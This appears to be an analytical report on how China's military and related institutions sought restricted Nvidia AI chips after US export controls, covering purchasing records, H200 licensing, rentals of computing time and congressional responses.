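Stockpiled chips stay useful for a long time. Allen and Goldston write that DeepSeek reportedly trained a leading model released in May 2024 on A100s it had acquired before the October 2022 controls. Stockpiled chips can also be resold inside China. The resale needs a licence, but the chips cross no border where an American official could notice it.

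## Nvidia chips in Chinese military purchasing records after 2022

Chinese military units kept requesting Nvidia's A100 and H100 by name in public purchasing notices after BIS restricted both chips in October 2022. John Costello, a former White House cyber official, studied these notices for WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) draws on more than 3,800 military and government purchasing records from 2019 to 2025, more than 540 of which name a particular AI chip. Costello examined twenty purchases in detail and mapped a network of 374 companies behind the trade.

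The table's counts for four restricted chips come from *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WireScreen's press release for the study.

| Chip | Records naming it | Licence needed for every buyer in China since |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | October 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | October 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | October 2023 |

Some of the A100's 177 records are requests from before October 2022, when most customers in China could buy the chip without a licence, so not all 177 were attempts to get a banned product. At least 218 of the 540 records name none of the four chips. Some of those may be for older models such as the V100, which falls below every limit BIS set in 2022 and 2023.

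WireScreen dates the A800's 70 records to the roughly twelve months when the country-wide rule did not cover that chip. The A100 averaged about 30 records a year, so military buyers seem to have turned quickly to the A800. A seller who knew the customer was a PLA unit still needed a US licence, but a local dealer could fill the order from stock.

### Who wanted the chips, and for what

The requests came from nearly every branch of the armed forces, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). The biggest buyer was the Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare and reconnaissance. (The PLA created it from an older force in April 2024, but WireScreen also uses the new name for earlier purchases.) Requests also came from the Rocket Force, the Air Force, the Aerospace Force, the Joint Logistics Support Force and the equipment arm of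 the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA.

Some of the units simulate nuclear explosions, some plan war games and some carry out cyberattacks. The A100 and A800 are much better for nuclear simulations than the H800, which has reduced 64-bit speed. GPUs suit war games because a computer can play the same battle thousands of times with different moves, and an AI system can learn from the results which moves tend to win.

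In January 2024 a Beijing unit of the Cyberspace Force asked for four servers with A100s and required that they run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Websites normally store a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, which is very hard to unscramble. Hashcat scrambles one guess after another and looks for a match. Because no guess depends on any other, a GPU can work on thousands at once. The New York Times quotes Costello's view that the unit most likely wanted to break into protected accounts, and possibly to train an AI system for hacking. Security staff also run hashcat to test their own organisation's passwords, so the notice does not prove an attack. Hashcat runs well on gaming cards, so a unit that only wanted to crack passwords would hardly have needed A100s.

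Another cyber unit bought A100s and A800s in 2023, along with security equipment from the American companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Juniper. WireScreen considers this consistent with a test range for offensive operations, where attackers practise against the equipment their targets use. It is also consistent with a range for training defenders, which needs much the same hardware.

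One contract in the study was far larger than the rest. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology, on the Entity List since 2015, awarded 395.99 million yuan (about $55 million) to Digital China, a distributor listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange, for a cluster of 474 nodes, or servers that work together as a single machine. Each node cost about 835,000 yuan. If every node held eight GPUs, as AI training servers typically do, the cluster would have 3,792. It might have far fewer, because many scientific clusters put GPUs in only some of their nodes.

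### Sixteen H100s and ten million hours

CSET has its own collection of PLA requests, which covers some of the same period as WireScreen's. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick reported in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that it contained hundreds of requests from 2023 to 2026 for advanced American-designed AI hardware, some of it controlled and some not. Most of the units that wanted American compute tried to buy the chips outright. McFaul and Bresnick described three requests in detail.

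In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s. It wanted them for modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, presumably how objects reflect radar and give off heat, with the help of two Chinese language models of 70 billion and 32 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the two models need 204 gigabytes of memory between them, which three H100s can provide. Sixteen have 1,280 gigabytes. Retraining all of a model's weights on new data takes about 16 bytes per weight by a common rule of thumb, because the computer must also store the corrections it is making:

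70 billion × 16 bytes = 1,120 gigabytes

The order was therefore just about big enough to retrain the larger model on the laboratory's own measurements. Sixteen chips also fill two standard servers, so the match may be a coincidence.

In a July 2025 notice, a military unit requested a server with H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". McFaul and Bresnick suggest that it could be used to model weapons, among other things. The H20 would be an odd choice for that, because its 64-bit speed is as low as the H800's. It seems more likely that the unit wanted to run a trained AI model.

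In the third request, from July 2024, a PLA unit sought 10 million core hours on a supercomputer and required a supplier able to provide V100 or A100 GPUs. A core hour is one processor core working for one hour, so the order equalled about 1,140 cores running for a year, or about eighteen 64-core servers. But core hours normally measure time on ordinary processors, and the published details do not show how much of the work was for the GPUs. The supplier could also have met the GPU requirement with V100s, which need no licence for an ordinary Chinese buyer.

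According to Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*, Business Insider found similar notices on the PLA's purchasing portal in August 2025. Three were for at least eight H20s to run the full-size version of DeepSeek's R1 model. R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and eight H20s have 768 gigabytes of memory, which suggests that whoever wrote those notices knew the hardware. Others were for H100s in their original packaging, to be installed on site.

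The PLA advertises for chips that the American government is trying to keep from it. *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*, from Tom's Hardware, points out that American export rules do not make it an offence in China to buy or use the chips. The PLA also wants offers from companies it has never dealt with. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) think this is probably why many notices are so specific, even about cyberattacks and weapons in orbit. Their CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024.

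### How the buyers adapted

After the controls of 2022 and 2023, the PLA bought from a wider range of suppliers. The 374 companies in the network WireScreen identified range from decades-old national firms to shell companies with a single employee, some of which bid for orders from only one blacklisted buyer. Some companies that had traded in food abruptly became GPU distributors.

Sitonholy, the Tianjin distributor that appeared in the PLA's 2020 contracts, also won a 780,000-yuan order in 2022 to supply accelerators to a Cyberspace Force unit in Guangdong, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. Sitonholy was then one of Nvidia's top-tier partners in China, though Nvidia says it has done no business with the company for several years. In late 2022, a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a telecoms design institute a 2.56 million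 yuan building contract that included four Nvidia workstations, a purchase that a search for chip sales could easily miss.

WireScreen does not allege that Nvidia or any other American company knew about the deals. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, sees no sign that American companies supply the PLA and thinks independent distributors probably do.

Military buyers also lowered some of their technical requirements, which let suppliers offer whatever they could get. Buyers often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from Sugon or Inspur, two Chinese brands that the PLA approves as domestic. The United States put Sugon on the Entity List in 2019 and Inspur in 2023. WireScreen treats buying the chips this way as a disguise, because the purchase looks like that of a Chinese server. The disguise may be meant to satisfy the military's own auditors rather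 than to fool Americans, since Chinese regulations encourage the armed forces to buy domestic technology.

Renting computing power is the adaptation that will probably cause BIS the most trouble. The Joint Logistics Support Force awarded a contract worth up to 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) for GPU time to Paratera, a listed Chinese company that sells access to computers. At an illustrative price of 10 yuan an hour, the full amount would buy 2 million hours, equivalent to about 228 GPUs running continuously for a year. The chips stay in a commercial data centre, and the military sends in calculations and receives the results over a network like any other customer, so customs officers have no shipment to stop. The New York Times reports that research institutes with military links increasingly used such rentals.

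A rule against selling chips to the PLA is hard to apply when the PLA rents computing time from a data centre, because the data centre's owner may have bought the chips lawfully before the controls and sold none since. Only the owner can see who the customers are, and even the owner may not know what the calculations are for.

### The Jiangnan Institute's unfilled orders

The controls made some purchases harder. The clearest case is the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, one of the Cyberspace Force's main research institutes, which the United States blacklisted in 2019 for developing supercomputers for the military. Costello told The New York Times that the institute seemed to have more trouble getting chips after the controls of 2022 and 2023. Some of its tenders for American AI technology ended without a purchase, and it had to reissue them in another form.

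A failed tender is better evidence of scarcity than most statements by either government, because the buyer had the money and wanted to spend it. It is not conclusive, since Chinese tendering law generally requires at least three bidders, and a tender can fail because too few companies noticed it or because the price was too low. Costello's argument depends on the timing, and it would be stronger with a count of how often the institute's tenders failed before 2022.

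PLA Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree" and that his colleagues were determined to narrow the gap. The Jerusalem Post published the remark in late 2025 as part of a Reuters investigation of Chinese military AI.

Costello estimates that the military took about a year to adapt. The figure is hard to interpret because buyers could switch to A800s for most of the first year after October 2022. Adapting became harder in October 2023, when BIS closed that route. Yet the Beijing cyber unit was requesting A100s by January 2024, and the research laboratory requested H100s in May 2025, both apparently expecting that someone could supply them.

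Costello says the controls caused "a lot of friction" and forced the military to compromise, but did not cut it off. The unfilled tenders and lower specifications are evidence of the friction and compromises. Purchasing records cannot confirm that the military still got the chips, because they don't show whether suppliers delivered what they promised.

### From a request to a chip in a rack

A tender proves only that a unit wanted something, had a budget for it and thought a supplier might exist. For example, the PLA withdrew one of the requests Business Insider found, which was for an Nvidia computing module for a 33-pound robot dog.

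An award notice is stronger evidence than a tender, because a named company has agreed to deliver on the military's terms. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, includes both kinds of record. It reports that a state telecoms institute awarded a contract for four A100s, while Shanghai Maritime University had only published a tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards. But a supplier that wins a contract may still fail to find the chips, or may deliver something else.

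WireScreen's records include tenders and supplier agreements, but none documents a final delivery. Costello told The New York Times that they showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military, and WireScreen said in the title of its press release that the PLA "has been acquiring" the chips. Both claims go further than the records. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wrote more carefully in its annual report, released on 18 November 2026, that China was "seeking to evade" the controls, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

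Some of the chips almost certainly arrived, though the best evidence comes from patent applications rather than purchasing records. Reuters found 35 applications, from a period of about two years, in which researchers at the National University of Defense Technology and the Seven Sons referred to using A100s. In June 2025 the Rocket Force University of Engineering filed one for a system that detects targets in satellite or aerial images, which it said it had trained on A100s. Reuters could not determine when the hardware had left the United States or Taiwan. The universities may have bought it before October 2022 or rented it later, and either would be weaker evidence that the controls on sales failed than a purchase in 2025 would be.

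A military contract won by a supplier of Nvidia products may not involve Nvidia products. The Wire China found in July 2026 that at least 23 Chinese companies on Nvidia's list of partners had won bids since 2022 to supply blacklisted or military-linked buyers, but the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia chips. One of the partners, Shandong Yiran, had won contracts from the PLA's Naval Aviation University and an unnamed military unit, and told the magazine that none involved Nvidia products. The company has an interest in denying it, but an award for "a server" does not contradict its claim. The Times says that in some of WireScreen's roughly 500 instances, the buyer gave only a technical specification. A supplier might meet such a specification with a Chinese chip.

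### Why 540 requests could mean almost any number of chips

Even a perfect count of requests would not give the number of chips. If each of the 540 records were for four chips, the total would be 2,160, and at sixteen each it would be 8,640. The defence university's cluster alone could contain more than 2,160 chips, or hardly any. Nvidia calls the PLA's purchases trivial, and the counts neither prove nor disprove this. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips from their documents.

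The number of requests can also rise because the controls are working. When the Jiangnan Institute failed to find a supplier and published its tender again, one unmet need produced two notices. Unless a researcher merges them, the military's difficulty buying chips will look like increased demand. The same purchase can also appear as both a tender and an award.

C4ADS (2026) counted chips rather than purchase requests, and found that Chinese universities and research institutions obtained at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without the usual credentials. The average price of about $30,000 a chip is plausible for an H100-class product. The count is a minimum, and most of the buyers were civilian institutions with government or defence ties, not PLA units. In an earlier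 review of more than 100,000 documents, which supported a New York Times investigation, C4ADS (2024) identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips after October 2022.

Public notices also leave out the most important purchases. Probasco and colleagues had no classified documents, and they found no requests for a major weapons system among the 9,000 they studied. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were three to six months, which suggests the requests were for prototypes and trials. Probasco's team could not tell whether the PLA had adopted any of the results. Some buyers hide their names in otherwise public documents, which The Wire China takes as a sign of a sensitive state organisation.

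The secret purchases might include more American chips than the public ones if the military wants to hide the trade, or fewer if it fears tampering. Anyone who estimates the total from public notices is assuming that American chips make up the same share of the secret purchases.

Outsiders have few ways to check these findings. The notices in CSET's study are no longer online, and CSET withholds references to individual documents because they are sensitive. WireScreen provides its full report only on request. It also has a commercial interest in the findings, since it sells a database of more than 20 million Chinese businesses that customers use to find out who owns a supplier and whether it has military ties. A report on 374 companies, some of them shells, helps promote that database. WireScreen gave the study to the Trump administration and Congress while they were debating Nvidia's sales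 to China, and briefed officials on it the week before publication.

This is a reason to check WireScreen's interpretation more than its raw material. CSET, C4ADS and Reuters ran their own searches and also found PLA units or military-linked institutes asking for or using A100s and H100s after the ban, so the basic finding does not depend on one company's database. Only the size of the network, the count of 540 and the year of adaptation depend on it. CSET has promised a fuller study of the PLA's requests for compute, which could test the count.

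## Conditional sales of the H200 and a blacklisted university that obtained it

Under the country-wide rule of October 2022, BIS did not have to judge individual Chinese buyers of the best AI chips, because the rule barred nearly all of them. The Trump administration partly went back to judging buyers in December 2025, when it decided to let approved Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, provided that the Chinese military could not use it. In October 2026, a university that had been on the Entity List for 25 years bought two H200s.

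### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just below the 2023 export limits. In April 2025 the US government told the company by letter that the chip still needed a licence because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for chips and supplies it could no longer use. By July the administration had promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20, citing security risks that Nvidia denied.

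According to JD Supra, Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could also sell the H200, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Its total processing performance is about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's, and it has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with 96 for the H20.

Unlike the H800 and H20, the H200 keeps the H100's full speed on the 64-bit arithmetic that simulations need. A laboratory that models explosions or airflow would have little use for an H20 but good reason to want an H200.

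### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips whose total processing performance is below 21,000 and whose memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The 2022 and 2023 limits did not cover memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which a chip reads its own memory.

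The table applies the two ceilings to four chips, using the manufacturers' published speeds.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both ceilings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS seems to have set the performance ceiling to fit AMD's chip, which is less than 1 percent below it. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H200's, and remains subject to the presumption of denial.

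Some of the conditions protect American customers. The exporter must certify that the United States has enough supply, and China may receive no more than half the volume that American customers buy. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before export.

The chips also may not go to military users, and the Chinese purchaser must have compliance procedures that include screening its own customers. Many purchasers are cloud companies that rent out computing time, so the rule requires safeguards to stop military users and blacklisted organisations from using the chips remotely. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* calls these requirements strict.

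The rule favours only shipments from the United States. Applications to ship the same chips from a third country, or to transfer them within China, still face a presumption of denial, as Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains. The H200 is made in Taiwan, so each chip has to enter the United States before it can go to China under the new policy. The US government collects its 25 percent as a tariff when the chip arrives. The chips probably take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

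Conditional sales are a better arrangement than the year of unrestricted A800 sales, because BIS learns the buyer's name and the quantity before anything ships. But after delivery, BIS relies on a Chinese company to enforce a U.S. rule against its own country's armed forces by keeping military customers away from the chips.

There is also doubt about how carefully BIS examined the applications. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The Commerce Department says the January rule imposes significant additional security requirements on applicants.

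### How many chips BIS licensed and how many arrived

BIS approved exports of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, including the H200 and the MI325X, to Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026. That was about a quarter of the 3.4 million that exporters had asked for. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released these figures in November 2026 using a power under export-control law (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026)).

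The approved buyers included Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000). All four are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips. In *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, the former US official Chris McGuire called this "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had conducted a serious security review.

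That criticism needs some qualification. The Pentagon did not formally list Alibaba, Baidu and BYD until June 2026, after BIS had approved these licences, though it had briefly posted their names in February. It cited no military contracts in its published reasons for listing them. McGuire also spoke of chips "sent to China", but the entries in the licence records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

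Far fewer chips arrived. Reuters found no deliveries by May 2026, and in July Kessler told Mast's committee that there had been "very few". By August, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

The best official sales figure comes from Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress. She said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and was no longer shipping them. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she did not explain why. At an illustrative $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips.

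That is hard to reconcile with the roughly 600,000 H200s that two people told Reuters were stored in Hong Kong in early November, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. At the same price, they would be worth $18 billion. Either most of them had not yet been sold to Chinese customers, or the sources' number is too high. Mainland China probably had tens of thousands of licensed H200s.

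Chinese government restrictions are the main reason for the gap. In July, Chinese officials told companies that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training AI models, possibly fewer than 200,000 chips in all, but should prefer Chinese processors for running models. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes this to The Information. China also made companies keep most of their US-licensed allowance outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

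### The arguments for and against selling

Trump said the sales would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", in a statement quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. A 25 percent tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would bring in about $600 million. Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

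Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, argued that sales would preserve America's technological lead and keep Chinese customers reliant on American technology. Much AI software depends on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which works only on Nvidia's chips. A company that switches to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and retest a lot of code, and then has less reason to switch back. Supporters also argue that every H200 sold takes an order away from Huawei, leaving it with less money and fewer users to help improve its chips.

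Mast made the opposing case in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). If Nvidia could sell its chips freely to the Chinese Communist Party, he said, "the CCP would likely overtake us in the AI arms race". Expert witnesses at the same hearing did not think China was about to take the lead, but warned that more American chips could strengthen its AI and its military. Other members of Congress said the chips would likely be used for weapons design and intelligence analysis.

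The argument about Huawei depends on Chinese companies buying H200s instead of Huawei chips. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, the H200s add to China's total supply. Beijing's import policy also weakens the argument, because it allows H200s mainly for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and protects Huawei's market by reserving other work for Chinese processors.

Chinese companies nevertheless depend on Nvidia. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with the export rules, with a combined sticker price of over $35 billion. Chinese companies evidently still want Nvidia's products, even though their government would prefer that they choose alternatives.

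### Northwestern Polytechnical University

Northwestern Polytechnical University, in Xi'an, does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites. It won the most AI contracts of any of the Seven Sons of National Defence in CSET's data. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in 2001 over alleged work on missile proliferation, and in 2019 adopted a policy of refusing most licences for it. The January 2026 rule did not change these restrictions.

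A purchasing record dated 21 October 2026 shows that the university bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000) from a local supplier, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology. Reuters found the record and reported on it in November in a story carried by AsiaOne, *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). The university, Nvidia and BIS did not respond to Reuters, which could not find contact details for the supplier.

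The chips were for the university's management school, which may want them for ordinary economics or logistics research. The legal restrictions apply regardless, because the Entity List covers the whole university. However, the possible civilian use makes the purchase weaker evidence of weapons work, and the record contains no reference to such work.

The university also signed five contracts in 2026 to rent computing capacity from Chinese companies:

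- In January its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts, for 441,700 and 441,000 yuan, for access to servers with eight H200s each. The stated uses were fine-tuning AI models (training a finished model further for a particular task) and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.
- Other rentals gave the university access to eight A100s and eight A800s.
- In April another of its institutes paid 375,000 yuan for computing services that required at least 24 A100s. The work was structural and fluid-dynamics simulation.

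If each January contract was for one server, the price was about 11 yuan per chip per hour, close to the 10 yuan an hour at which another supplier offered H800s to the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2026. Renting the sixteen H200s for seven months cost less than 900,000 yuan, while buying them at the price the management school paid would have cost about 7 million yuan.

Renting chips also avoids much of American export law. The rules have traditionally treated computing time as a service rather than an export of the chip, so a data centre can rent out A100s without transferring them. The January rule's remote-access safeguards apply only to chips exported under that rule, not to A100s and A800s that reached China years earlier or H200s that arrived without a licence.

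### Where the H200s came from

Nobody has shown publicly where the university's H200s came from. The records contain little about their origin or the location of the rented servers, so the case does not show that anyone diverted licensed chips.

Reuters found that no licensed H200s had reached Chinese buyers by May 2026. There was also no stock of lawfully imported ones from earlier years, because Nvidia began selling the H200 only after the 2023 limits took effect. If the servers in the January rentals were already running that month, their chips must have entered China without a licence, or the servers were in another country.

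The October purchase is more ambiguous, because tens of thousands of licensed H200s had probably arrived by then. The price does not resolve the ambiguity. The university paid about 437,000 yuan a chip, while an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market that month, or more than 750,000 yuan a chip including the rest of the machine. The supplier may have had a cheaper source, or may have bought the chips before prices rose, since a server had cost about a third as much a year earlier.

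The university may also never have received the chips. Chinese law requires purchasing agencies to verify that a supplier can fill an order before announcing the winner, which makes delivery likely but does not prove it.

### Other buyers inside China

Reuters reviewed 26 purchasing and corporate records from 2026 and found other universities and research institutes buying or renting restricted Nvidia chips. A longer version of its report, *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026), has the details in this table. The last column is the price divided by the number of chips.

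| Buyer | Purchase in 2026 | Price in yuan | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | Two H200s | 874,700 | 437,000 |
| Shenzhen University | Three H100s | 769,800 | 257,000 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | Server with one H100 | 355,000 | 355,000 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | Four A100s | 344,000 | 86,000 |
| Beihang University | Four A800s | 489,000 | 122,000 |
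| Public institution in Shenzhen | Six A100s | 484,800 | 81,000 |

These purchases total twenty chips, too few to be alarming by themselves. Beihang is one of the Seven Sons, but most of the other buyers are less obviously military. The A100s and A800s may have entered China lawfully before BIS restricted them. That is much less likely for the H100s, because Nvidia began shipping them in volume only after the US government had told the company not to sell them to China.

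The National Supercomputing Center in Jinan also bought Nvidia equipment. BIS had put it on the Entity List in 2021, along with Phytium and three other national supercomputing centres. In June 2026 the center awarded a Tianjin company a contract worth 148,500 yuan (about $22,000) for "one batch" of RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop AI computers. At launch prices of roughly $2,000 per card and $4,000 per computer, that would buy no more than about ten devices.

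Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) notes that the standard RTX 5090 needs a licence for China, but Nvidia sells special versions there. The award notice does not make clear which version the centre bought. Nvidia openly sells the DGX Spark in China, but Radio Free Asia says the Jinan centre is barred from buying or using either product because of its listing. That may be too broad, since The Wire China found that companies in China could lawfully sell some equipment from outside the United States even to certain listed universities.

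A separate Reuters review, *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects* (Baptista, 2026), found much larger sums. It covered more than 150 purchasing notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures, and found Chinese computing projects built around restricted H100, H200 and H800 chips with a combined reported value of more than 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion).

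The figure includes buildings and power systems, and combines plans and signed contracts with finished installations, so it is not an estimate of chip purchases. At a site in Gansu province, for example, thousands of Nvidia chips were due to be installed before the end of the year, but Reuters could not establish whether they had arrived. The documents do show that developers and local governments were willing to plan expensive buildings around chips that their suppliers were not supposed to have.

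Nvidia has said it is effectively shut out of China's data-centre market, and Huang said in 2025 that its share there had fallen from 95 percent to zero. The research firm IDC nevertheless estimated that Nvidia accounted for 34 percent of AI processor shipments in China in the first half of 2026. As Baptista notes, the figures measure different things, and IDC's does not show how restricted chips reached their users.

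### Why a stock of chips inside China weakens the conditions

An end-user condition works best while chips are scarce in China, because a blacklisted buyer then needs someone to bring them into the country. Once thousands of chips are there, the buyer can get them from any willing seller within China.

Even inspections would catch few small diversions. Suppose a company has 150,000 licensed H200s and quietly passes on sixteen, the number of H100s that a PLA laboratory requested in May 2025. An inspector who checked a random 1,000 of the 150,000 would have only about a one in ten chance of finding any missing:

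1 − (1 − 16/150,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.10

Lawful sales also make smuggling harder to detect. Before the first licensed deliveries in 2026, an H200 in a mainland server room had almost certainly arrived in breach of US rules. Now an investigator would have to trace its serial number to know whether it had. And a company that receives new H200s can sell or rent out its old A100s, which the new conditions do not cover and which are still useful for simulation.

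The licences give BIS some leverage over large buyers. Tencent has far more to lose from a cut-off than a little-known dealer in Shaanxi, and it could search its customer records much more easily than BIS could. But that leverage depends on the prospect of further sales. Chinese companies have less reason to care whether BIS would approve their next order now that Nvidia is no longer shipping and Beijing is withholding import permits.

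Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, told Reuters that the government should examine "who ultimately uses the computing power—and for what purpose". For rented chips, that would mean monitoring data centres, which is even harder in China than finding out who bought the hardware.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, soon after Trump's announcement. It would treat sales of advanced AI chips to adversary countries somewhat like arms sales, by requiring the government to notify Congress and giving lawmakers 30 days to review them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). The bill also calls for certification that the chips will not serve an adversary's military. If the buyer were a Chinese cloud company, U.S. officials would have to certify how its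 customers will use the chips, even though only the company can see who those customers are.

Accounts differ on which chips the bill covers. Bloomberg Government reported that the draft applied to processors at least as capable as the H20. In *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*, Tom's Hardware interpreted the bill as letting Nvidia ship the H20 and AMD ship the MI308 without a licence, provided the buyers were not blacklisted.

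The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, despite White House opposition (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). ArcaMax reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a social media post that said the bill would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States against China. In July, Beijing denounced a plan to add the bill and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

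Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the plan on 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. By 8 December the House's defence bill contained all three measures and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. If enacted, the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The H200 is a generation older, and BIS could keep licensing it case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

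## Chinese companies' use of chips outside China, and the rule of November 2026

BIS's conditions on the H200 apply to chips exported to China. Chinese companies can also use American chips in other countries, often without breaking any rule. They can buy the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore or rent time on them from a data centre in Malaysia. An intermediary can also buy chips in a third country and smuggle them into China.

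The exporter's documents list Singapore or Malaysia as the destination, so a rule about shipments to China does not stop any of this at the point of sale. But the legal status of the three routes has differed greatly.

| Route | Did US rules allow it? |
|---|---|
| Selling a restricted chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad | Generally yes until late 2023. Since then only with a licence, though critics say this requirement lapsed for a time before May 2026 |
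| Sending a restricted chip to China through a third country | Not without a licence since October 2022 |
| Renting out a chip in a third country to a Chinese customer | Yes until 19 November 2026. Since then large rentals need a licence |

### Why renting abroad was lawful

Like most chip rentals inside China, rentals abroad were not restricted by the rules. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was outside its rules, and it took the same position in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent a Shanghai company chips that exporters could not have sold to that company without a licence.

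Chinese companies reportedly did this on a large scale. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites reports that Alibaba was training its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres to get access to Nvidia chips. ByteDance was reportedly using a company called Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia. The project was worth more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times as much as the hardware Aolani reportedly had before. The B200 is too powerful to qualify even under the relaxed licensing policy of January 2026. If they ran at the same share of their top speed as the H100s in the earlier example, 36,000 B200s could train a model with 70 billion weights in a little over two days.

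These are commercial companies, and they probably use most of the computing they rent abroad for chatbots, advertising and video recommendations. A PLA unit would have good reason not to send secret calculations to a foreign data centre, where the operator or the local government might access them. It can rent computing inside China instead, as Northwestern Polytechnical University did. The military is more likely to benefit indirectly, when a company trains a better model in Malaysia, brings the weights back to China and releases them publicly, which lets the armed forces use them too.

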